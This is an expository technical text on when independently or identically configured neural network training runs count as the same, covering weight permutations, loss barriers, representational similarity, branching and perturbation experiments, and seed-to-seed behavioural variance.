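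## When two trained networks count as the same

Two of the transformers in Singh and colleagues' experiments could share a dominant strategy even though their second layers were not equally useful to a fresh network. Whether they count as the same therefore depends on whether one compares strategies or layers. Researchers also compare networks by their weights, the loss at points between those weights, their internal representations and their individual predictions. Claims about path dependence sometimes seem to conflict because researchers are comparing networks at different levels.

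### Weights and the order of neurons

The simplest measure is the distance between the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. If it is zero, the networks are identical. A large distance is only weak evidence that the networks behave differently, because very different weights can compute the same function.

Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the output is

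f(x) = v₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂x).

In network A, w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, and both output weights are 1. The first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so f(x) = |x|. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. The order doesn't change their sum, so B also returns |x|.

The distance between A and B is √8, or about 2.83. A network whose weights are all zero is closer to A than B is, at a distance of 2, although it returns 0 for every input. The average of A and B also returns 0 for every input, because w₁ and w₂ both average to zero. Averaging fails here because it merges a neuron that responds to positive inputs with one that responds to negative inputs.

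Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa calculate in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) that the neurons in a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons can be reordered in about 10^3,498 ways without changing the network's function. Nothing in the data favours one order over another, so runs with different starting weights generally end with weights that are far apart, even if they learn the same function. Nearly all training is path-dependent when measured by weight distance, but much of that dependence does not affect what the networks do.

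### The loss between two networks

The loss barrier uses the landscape between two networks instead of the distance. Move in a straight line from weights θ_A to weights θ_B, and let λ be the fraction of the way covered. The barrier is

B = max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B) ].

Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.60. That is 0.45 above the average of their losses, 0.15. If the rise is smaller everywhere else on the line between them, the barrier is 0.45. Two networks with a barrier close to zero have linear mode connectivity, so averaging their weights doesn't reduce performance much.

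Two networks can compute the same function even when the barrier between them is high. Suppose A and B are both trained on the inputs 1 and −1, each with target 1, and the loss is the squared error. Along the line from A to B, the loss rises from 0 to 0.25 a quarter of the way along and to 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0. The barrier is 1, although A and B compute the same function.

A zero barrier also doesn't show that two networks compute the same function. The linear regression runs that ended at (1, 2) and (1.8, 1.6) have no barrier between them, because every point on the line joining them fits the training example, but their predictions for new inputs differ. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that real networks with zero barrier still had somewhat different representations, probably because such networks can perform differently on individual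 examples.

Kwok and colleagues also compared barriers with weight distances. They disturbed one of two identical networks, continued training both in the same way, and then measured the barrier and the distance between them. In ResNets, a common type of image classifier, networks that ended farther apart tended to have higher barriers between them. In pretrained language models being fine-tuned for a specific task, the two measures showed little or no correlation.

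### Paths that bend

In 2018, two research groups found curved paths of nearly constant loss between independently trained networks. The two-neuron example shows how a curved path can avoid a barrier if the network has a spare neuron. We can add a third neuron to A and set its output weight to zero, so that it has no effect at first.

1. Set the spare neuron's input weight to 1, and gradually transfer the first neuron's output weight to it. The two neurons now do the same job, so the output stays the same.
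2. The first neuron is now unused. Change its input weight to −1 and transfer the second neuron's output weight to it.
3. The second neuron is now unused. Change its input weight to 1 and transfer the third neuron's output weight to it.

The network has become B, with an unused third neuron, and it returned |x| throughout. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result for a family of linear networks, where low-loss paths connect all of the family's perfect solutions once reordering of the neurons is allowed.

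A curved path between two networks is weak evidence that they are alike. According to Kwok and colleagues, earlier theory and experiments suggest that such paths may connect most or all solutions. If so, finding one does not distinguish similar networks from different ones. A straight path is a more demanding test, and it is useful in practice because it allows the two networks to be averaged.

### One basin after reordering

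*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) identifies two known ways to obtain networks with linear mode connectivity. One is to train two copies of a partly trained network. The other is to train two networks independently and then reorder the neurons of one to match the other.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions that SGD finds for sufficiently wide networks lie in a single basin once their neurons are suitably reordered. If they are right, much of the apparent variety among training runs comes from differences in neuron order.

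Git Re-Basin tests this by looking for the right order. Its fastest method, weight matching, reorders network B as follows:

1. Choose one hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
2. Find the order of its neurons that best matches the incoming and outgoing weights of the same layer in A. Fast exact methods exist for this step.
3. Repeat for the other layers in random order until no layer changes.

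The procedure took 3 seconds for the network with three hidden layers and just over three minutes for a ResNet widened 32-fold. It can miss the best overall order, because finding that order is computationally intractable in general. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching neurons by their responses to data and learning the order by training. Learning the order gave the best results but required a lot of computation.

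Weight matching removed the barrier between independently trained networks on MNIST. It did the same on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when the ResNets were wide enough. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the barrier fell by 67 per cent. The methods failed on narrow networks, on networks early in training, on some combinations of optimiser and learning rate, and on ConvNeXt, an architecture that allows few reorderings.

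These failures do not refute the conjecture, because a better order might exist. However, Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that no reordering can connect. Each has two hidden layers of two neurons and checks whether a point lies in the upper left quarter of a square. One network tests the vertical position in its first layer and the horizontal position in its second, and the other does the reverse. Only four reorderings are possible, and all of them leave a barrier.

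The two constructed networks give the same output at every point in the square, so a barrier that survives reordering does not prove that two networks compute different functions. Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the example does not contradict the conjecture. It shows that the conjecture, if true, depends on which solutions SGD finds, not on the architecture alone.

The claim that many networks share one basin is stronger than the claim that any two can be aligned. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines a weak version of the conjecture in which the right order of neurons may differ for every pair. Merging several networks requires compatible orders. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises Git Re-Basin's method for merging several networks, which matches each network to the average of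 the others, because that average may have a high loss. Merging in pairs avoids this problem.

### A low barrier without matching features

The networks in these successful tests were very wide, and width alone can remove a barrier. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks without reordering them. For ResNets widened 32-fold, the loss barrier was 0.09 without reordering and 0.17 with weight matching, a difference within the variation between trials. Accuracy also remained high after they randomly reordered the neurons.

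A four-neuron version of the earlier example shows how this is possible. Suppose network A uses only the first two neurons to compute |x|, and network B uses only the last two. Averaging the two networks' weights makes all four neurons active, but halves every weight. Since each pair's input and output weights are both halved, each pair contributes a quarter of |x|. The total is half of |x|, so multiplying the output by 2 restores the original function.

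Ito and colleagues found the same pattern in wide networks. The features of A and B lay in nearly separate directions, so the averaged network acted like an ensemble that adds the outputs of the two networks. Its outputs were too small, which increased the loss but hardly affected which class scored highest. The barriers were therefore near zero only after the outputs were rescaled. The effect disappeared when weight decay was too weak.

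So two networks with different features can have almost no barrier between them, provided each leaves the other's features intact in the averaged network. This removes one of the most natural reasons to believe that a low barrier means the networks learned the same thing, though it does not disprove the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues.

### Wider symmetries in transformers

Reordering neurons is only one way to change weights without changing the function. A transformer's layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Rotating this list mixes its entries but preserves lengths and angles, and the surrounding weights can be adjusted so that the network still computes the same function. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) included such rotations when aligning small transformers trained from different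 seeds. The table shows the loss barrier on test data.

| Alignment | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Suitable rotations removed the barriers that remained between the image models after reordering. With reordering alone, the models would have seemed to be in different basins. Whether two runs share a basin therefore depends on which weight changes the researchers treat as irrelevant.

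Theus and colleagues found the rotations by training them to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. Every rotation leaves the aligned network's function unchanged, so this search cannot make the two networks' predictions more alike. It shows that the networks have equivalent versions that average well, but not that they make the same predictions. The language models were also small, with six layers, and a barrier of 0.41 remained between them.

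### Representations and their neighbours

Representational similarity compares how two networks arrange the same inputs internally. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces. Put these lists in a table X for one network and Y for the other, with a row for each input, and subtract the average of each column. The linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

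where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if one reorders the neurons, rotates the representation or multiplies it all by a constant. Networks A and B have a CKA of 1.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange the tested inputs. It does not measure how later layers use a representation, and features that vary little contribute little to the score even if the output depends on them. A high score therefore does not guarantee that two networks make the same predictions or that their weights can be averaged. Networks with a low score may still give the same answers, because later layers can turn different arrangements into the same output.

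The strongest case for convergence at this level is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model processes images and another text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this that the factors that bring models closer to one another should also bring them closer to human brains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers do not agree on what the models are converging towards.

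Part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity scores are calculated and reported. For two unrelated sets of d random features measured on n inputs, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.5 for 1,024 features and 0.89 for 8,192, so wider models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Deeper models also tend to score higher because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

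Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They repeatedly shuffled which text went with which image, recalculated the final score each time, and set zero at the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded. If that score is 0.89 and the raw score is 0.92, the corrected score is (0.92 − 0.89)/(1 − 0.89), or about 0.27.

Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of image and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. A measure of whether each input has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models had a correlation of about 0.85 before and after the correction. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the distances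 between them.

Suppose one network places six pictures on a line: two cats at 0 and 1, two dogs at 10 and 11, and two cars at 20 and 21. A second network swaps the cats with the dogs. Each picture keeps the same nearest neighbour, so the networks agree perfectly on this measure, but their CKA is only 0.25.

The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the best match among many layers can itself remove the upward trend in CKA, so models might still be converging in their overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the scores differ both in the scale they measure and in what they compare. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), objects to the further inference that similar representations reflect a single underlying reality, since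 models can also share spurious correlations.

Even the neighbour result is only limited evidence about path dependence. The correlation of 0.85 means that more capable models tend to agree more, not that they share 85 per cent of their neighbours. It also comes from comparing different models, so it does not measure how much two runs of the same model differ. Still, the result makes it less likely that accidents of training determine which inputs a capable model treats as similar.

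### The same answers by different algorithms

A more direct test is to give both networks the same inputs and count how often they choose the same label. Two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate can disagree on between 0 and 20 per cent of the images. A single disagreement proves that the networks compute different functions, but agreement on the tested inputs does not show that they would agree on others or that they reached their answers in the same way.

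Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two different methods in small networks that learned addition modulo 59. Both methods place the numbers around a circle. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers a and b. It gives each possible answer c the score

cos(ω(a + b − c)),

where ω sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

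In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 12 + 4 all equal 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. The network can therefore read the answer from the slice of the circle in which the midpoint falls. Its score is

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The additional factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, both midpoints lie at the centre of the clock, so the method cannot distinguish the sums. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles, a Pizza network still got 91.4 per cent of the sums right and a Clock network got all of them.

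Even when two networks give the same answers, their scores show which algorithm each one uses. For a given correct answer, a Pizza network's confidence depends on the difference between the two inputs, while a Clock network's does not. For single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

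Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the settings or starting weights can change which algorithm a network learns. However, their main Pizza and Clock networks also differed in architecture, with attention fixed only in the Pizza network. The comparison shows that the training data alone do not determine the algorithm, but not how often identical settings produce both algorithms.

Whether these are two algorithms or one also depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of identifying a number from several partial clues. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. In one Pizza network, one group favoured answers about four apart. Combining the groups leaves one answer. The abstract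 and detailed descriptions can both be correct, but only the detailed one predicts which sums a Pizza network will handle poorly.

### The same features in different encodings

Two networks can also learn the same features but store them differently. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily, keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same and changing only the scale of the starting weights. A conference version, *Same features, different encodings*, presents the work as a study of path dependence.

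One task was to classify a 16 by 16 grid of tiny magnets as ordered or disordered. In both kinds of network, every neuron in the final layer closely tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions. On modular addition, both kinds learned waves, and each neuron mostly used a single frequency.

Manning-Coe and colleagues then removed the smallest weights from each layer and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On modular addition, some steadily trained networks could lose far more weights than the grokked ones. In one setting with stronger weight decay, removing 95 per cent of the weights reduced accuracy by 5 per cent.

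The features were not fully intact at that extreme, because the neurons no longer concentrated on single frequencies. The advantage also disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it never appeared on the magnet task. The experiment is good evidence that training history can affect how a network stores what it has learned, but it does not support a general rule that steady training produces more compact networks.

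### Which disagreements remain

Some disputes about path dependence are verbal. If two wide ResNets trained from different seeds have weights that are far apart but no loss barrier between them after their neurons are reordered, it is equally correct to say they found different solutions or the same one. Likewise, it is equally correct to count the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms or as two versions of one. Mingard and colleagues' claim about the probabilities of functions is also compatible with large differences in weights.

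The right level of comparison depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to average two networks needs a low loss barrier between them, and someone who wants to replace one network with another needs matching predictions on the inputs the replacement will receive. Matching predictions are not enough if the networks will be trained further or pruned, because networks with the same predictions can respond differently to the same change.

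Other disagreements remain even when researchers compare networks at the same level. They still do not know whether separate training runs of ordinary-width networks or large transformers end up in a single basin, or whether overall representations converge once similarity scores are measured against a fair baseline. The Clock and Pizza comparison also does not establish how often identically configured runs learn different algorithms.

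The three views conflict most directly over what networks predict for individual inputs. Suppose two networks make different predictions on certain inputs halfway through training, and both then get the same further training. If the effects of earlier training wear off, these differences should fade. If the path of training determines which solution a network reaches, some should persist however long training continues. If history matters only at certain stages, whether the differences persist should depend on whether the networks diverged during one of those stages.

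## How early in training the outcome is fixed

Researchers test when a run's outcome becomes fixed by copying a partly trained network and finishing each copy's training separately. If copies made at step 100 end in different basins but copies made at step 2,000 always end in the same one, the basin became fixed between those steps. Most of these experiments compare only basins, so conclusions about behaviour need a separate argument.

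### Branching a run

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the branching experiment for image classifiers.

1. Train a network from random weights for t steps.
2. Make two copies.
3. Finish training both, giving each copy its own random data order and its own random alterations to the images.
4. Measure the barrier between the finished networks.
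5. Repeat for other values of t.

"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" describes experiments in which two copies of a network were trained from the same weights at step t, each with the data in a different order. The network was considered stable at that step if classification error rose by less than two percentage points along the straight line between the copies' final weights. Only a small network trained on MNIST was stable from the start. In the larger networks, the error halfway between the copies rose to the level of random guessing.

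All the networks became stable later, between under 2 per cent and 20 per cent of the way through training. Copies made later have less time to move apart, which alone could have produced this result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two networks, restarting the learning-rate schedule and training every copy for a full-length run. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

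Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked several other quantities alongside the barrier. In ResNets trained on small photographs, the barrier fell to about zero for copies made after two or three epochs. The neural tangent kernel changed rapidly during those epochs, then at a slower, steady rate.

They also measured the distance between two networks' predictions by dividing the share of test images on which the networks disagree by the share expected if their errors were independent. Two ten-class networks that are each wrong on 10 per cent of images would disagree on 18.9 per cent by chance, so actual disagreement on 9.4 per cent gives a distance of about 0.5. Copies in different basins were farther apart than copies in the same basin. But even after the barrier had vanished, copies that separated later made more similar predictions. The predictions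 therefore become fixed more gradually than the choice of basin, which is settled by a fairly clear point in training.

Features also keep developing after the basin is fixed. Fort and colleagues froze the kernel at different epochs and trained using only the features it had at that point. A kernel frozen after three or four epochs gave about a third of the error of the initial kernel, but to match ordinary training they had to freeze it after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs.

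### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network with random weights contains a small subnetwork that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. To find one, researchers train the whole network, delete its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again. This method worked in small networks but failed in larger ones.

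Frankle and colleagues trained pruned networks to full accuracy by rewinding the surviving weights to their values shortly after the start of training. A ResNet-20 with 16.8 per cent of its weights left finished 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network when rewound to the start, but matched it when rewound to about step 500. The heavily pruned networks they tested reached full accuracy and became stable at about the same rewinding point.

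| Network and data | Full network becomes stable | Pruned network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

The first few hundred steps therefore give the surviving weights something that their random starting values lack. But those steps alone do not determine the subnetwork, because the experimenters choose which weights to delete only after training is complete. The match between stability and accuracy holds only over a range of pruning levels. A lightly pruned network trains to full accuracy even when the deleted weights are chosen at random.

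### Changing a single weight

In Frankle and colleagues' experiment, the copies receive different noise at every remaining step, so a barrier between them might come from one early difference that grew or from thousands of later ones that added up. Kwok and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing one copy once and then giving both the same further training, a method called common continuation. Without the change, the two copies ended up identical.

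The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of one extra batch, a direction that training might have taken, while a Gaussian perturbation moves them in a random direction. The size of each is measured relative to the network's starting weights.

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a batch perturbation of 0.01 per cent at the start of training led to a large barrier between the perturbed and unperturbed copies at the end. Applying this change to a single weight was still enough to put the two copies in separate basins. A change that small is well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces, so fixing the seed does not guarantee the same basin unless the computation is also exactly repeatable.

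This extreme sensitivity was brief. The same perturbations had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues applied them about 125 steps into a run of 25,000 (0.5 per cent). Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10 per cent of the starting scale produced a barrier. The direction hardly mattered at the start, when both kinds of perturbation caused high barriers, but later the networks withstood random perturbations better than those in directions that training tends to explore.

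A single change partway through training can therefore be harmless even if continued noise from the same point is harmful. When Kwok and colleagues made their perturbation the same size as ordinary SGD noise, the barriers were never higher than those from the original branching experiment.

### What makes a run more stable

Lengthening the warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of training made the ResNets more stable. The warm-up is the initial period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. A shallower, wider network with a similar number of weights was even more stable, though the comparison does not show how much depth and width each contributed. Using the longer warm-up with this network helped further, but perturbations at the start of training still caused barriers. Replacing SGD with Adam made training less stable.

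The evidence on batch size is inconsistent. Kwok and colleagues write in their main text that larger batches improved stability and weight decay reduced it, but their appendix reports the opposite for both. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which large batches and small learning rates counteracted the effects of SGD noise. That finding is easier to explain, because averaging over four times as many examples halves the typical noise in the gradient. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, both copies see the same batches, so this benefit disappears and any effect of batch size must come from the path the run takes through the loss landscape.

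### Reordered neurons and "chaos"

Two copies of one network begin with their neurons in the same order, but training might reorder them and so create a barrier between the copies. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any reordering with weight matching, which reduces barriers between networks with different starting weights. It did not lower the barriers between the copies at all. The copies' internal representations also grew less similar as the barrier rose, as measured by a form of CKA that ignores neuron order.

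Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably differ in function. Their case is good but incomplete, because weight matching can miss the best order of neurons. In the transformers they tested, it left every neuron in place, and it does not consider the rotations that Theus and colleagues needed to align transformers.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) connects the choice of basin to the leading singular vectors of the weight matrices, the directions each layer amplifies most. Copies in the same basin largely shared these directions. Random perturbations early in training, before the leading directions had settled, both raised the barrier and eliminated this overlap. One possible explanation is that averaging two networks preserves the directions they share and cancels only minor ones, which matter less for performance.

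Researchers often call the unstable early phase chaotic, and Kwok and colleagues named the effect of their tiny perturbations the butterfly effect. In a simple chaotic system, a small gap of size ε grows like

ε · e^(λt),

where λ is a positive growth rate, so a gap that starts a hundred times larger stays a hundred times larger. The ResNets did not behave this way. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and the curves for large and small perturbations were nearly indistinguishable.

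A gap could still grow exponentially for a short time at the beginning of training. If it grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, as near the hump of the two-valley loss, it becomes a million times larger in 76 steps, and may then be too large to keep growing at that rate. But Kwok and colleagues did not establish the mechanism. "Chaos" here loosely means strong sensitivity that soon fades, whereas in a truly chaotic system the sensitivity would continue.

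### Fine-tuning can be unstable again

Fine-tuning starts from weights that training has already shaped, so one would expect it to be stable, and for ResNets it mostly was. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, perturbations of 0.001 and 0.1 per cent both left the copies about 39 units apart in weight space with no measurable barrier between them, so the copies had taken different routes within one basin.

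In language models, longer pretraining sometimes reduced stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 of MultiBERT, a rerun of the BERT language model. On two of five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the highest barriers. OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, showed a similar pattern on school mathematics problems, with higher barriers after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 4 billion.

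They suggest that the longest-trained models had fitted their pretraining data too closely and become brittle, but they did not test this. The unstable checkpoints did not lead to lower accuracy. On one of the two tasks, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, fine-tuning from the last MultiBERT checkpoint reached 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent from the first. These results average only two runs per setting, so the exact ranking of checkpoints is uncertain. But they do show that stability does not always increase with the total amount of training, since a network that is stable on one task can become sensitive again when training on another begins.

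### Language models during pretraining

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) replaced one of the 256 text sequences in a single batch while pretraining GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They did this at step 200 of 9,536, just as the learning rate reached its peak. The altered run was identical to an unaltered run until then and received the same data afterwards. They made this comparison 24 times, using three passages and eight seeds.

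By the end of training, the altered networks had moved as much as 44.1 per cent of the typical distance between runs with different seeds, but the barrier was only 3.0 per cent of the typical barrier between such runs. So one sequence moved the network a long way within its basin without pushing it out. Fifty steps after seeing one of the two prose passages, each network predicted that passage better than a network that had seen the other did, but by the end of training this advantage was no longer detectable.

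This agrees with the ResNet results, in that an ordinary disturbance 2 per cent of the way through training no longer changed the basin. But Speck and Shepard tried only one injection time, so they cannot say when the basin became fixed.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, tested later points in training and compared individual predictions. They trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At various checkpoints they made a tiny change to the weights or to one of Adam's running averages, then continued training the changed and unchanged copies on the same batches. Within 200 steps of a weight change of nominal size 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000, the copies' top predictions for the next token differed at 35.7 per cent of positions. In one test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56.0 per cent.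 The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the answers.

Changes to Adam's running averages had comparable effects. After 1,000 further steps, copies from the sensitive checkpoint still predicted different tokens at about 27 per cent of positions, compared with 1 to 1.5 per cent for copies from the insensitive one. Many of the changed predictions were near-ties, where a small shift in probability can change the most likely token, so the loss hardly changed.

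Step 2,000 is 40 per cent of the way through this run, far later than the unstable phase of a ResNet-20. With two other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints came at steps 1,500 and 3,500. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence for sensitive windows within an otherwise smooth run. But the learning rate may explain much of the pattern, since copies that take smaller steps have less opportunity to separate. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the copies' updates diverged, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score Liu and colleagues designed to find such windows.

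Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a fully pretrained OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights. After 1,000 steps, the copies disagreed at only 2.3 per cent of positions. Even so, about 36 per cent of the texts they generated differed, because one changed token alters the context for every token after it.

The ResNet and language-model results do not conflict, because they concern different properties. Liu and colleagues compared outputs and weights but not barriers, so the copies may have disagreed about many near-ties while staying in one basin. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give further evidence that predictions are not fixed at a definite point in training. They branched language models from a shared parent, trained them with different data orders, and found that disagreement shrinks as a power law in the length of training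 before the split.

### From basins to behaviour

The single-weight experiment shows that which basin a network ends up in depends on events at the start of training. Those events affect behaviour only if networks in different basins behave differently. Fort and colleagues' prediction distances suggest that they do, at least on individual images. Kwok and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two ResNet copies improved accuracy more when the copies' representations differed more, as one would expect if the copies made different mistakes. They did not find this pattern in a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

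The early choice has little effect on overall accuracy. Across the starting weights that Frankle and colleagues tried, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-20 varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. The choice may still affect which images a network gets wrong.

Altering one weight early in training sends the run to another basin, but nobody can predict which one. The change therefore acts much like a new seed, and this sensitivity doesn't show that early events steer training in any particular direction. It is compatible with the view that training samples from a fixed prior, because that view concerns only the odds of each outcome. An early intervention would challenge the view only if it shifted those odds, for instance by making networks rely on one feature more often than another. Random perturbations are not designed to test for such a shift.

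A network's behaviour can keep changing after its basin is fixed. Branching experiments measure only whether two copies of the network end up in the same basin. For example, two copies of a network that has memorised its training data could both switch to a general solution thousands of steps later and finish with no barrier between them. Their shared outcome may have been settled early, but a test at the moment of copying would still have shown the wrong behaviour.

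## How much identically configured runs differ in behaviour

Researchers test whether randomness in training affects behaviour by training the same network many times and changing only the random seed. Some find almost no difference in quality, while others find that one network has an ability that another lacks entirely.

### Lucky seeds

The best evidence that the variation can be harmless comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), which trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. That gap is large for CIFAR-10, where less than one point separated the two best methods for most of the benchmark's history.

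To find out whether networks with high test scores were really better than the others, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

The networks' errors on different images turned out to be almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks classified one particular image correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0 per cent of networks would get both right, and 21.8 per cent did. A network's score then behaves like the average of n separate coin flips, one per image. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the variance of the score is

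(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality between networks, which Jordan estimates at 0.033 points. The same estimate is much larger, at 0.52 points, for networks trained for only four epochs.

The fully trained networks are equally good, but they fail on partly different images. The same figures imply that for any two of them, there are about 420 test images that one gets right and the other gets wrong, although their total scores typically differ by only about 20 images.

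Jordan also found that the real differences between runs grow when the test images are unlike the training images. Among 1,000 ResNets trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in quality was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of object. With the larger spread, about one pair in every 50 runs would differ by more than a point on drawings.

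### A hundred copies of BERT

Out-of-distribution behaviour can vary far more than this. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

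On MNLI, the standard data set for this task, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes the shortcuts networks take. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. A network that relies on it will conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

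The copies were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS but varied widely on the one where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. If a shortcut works on almost all the training examples, little in the data pushes a network to abandon it, and small random differences between runs can determine whether it does. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of several equally successful solutions a run will find.

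Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) connected these differences to the loss landscape in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They measured the barriers between the same 100 networks, using only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples. The networks fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each and high barriers between them. Networks in the smaller cluster tended to treat sentences as unordered collections of words, while those in the larger one used sentence structure.

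Networks in the larger cluster, however, more often treated a sentence as implying every complete clause within it, and so classified "the artist slept" as following from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The basins therefore corresponded to different strategies, not simply to good and bad networks. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters on two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging grammar.

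*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the networks by HANS score as essentially equivalent to dividing them by basin. The original results, reported by Juneja and colleagues, are less clear-cut. Networks near the edge of the larger cluster behaved a little like those in the smaller one, and the clusters also differed somewhat in performance on ordinary examples. Even so, a network's basin helped to predict how it behaved on unfamiliar inputs, which the single-weight experiments had not shown.

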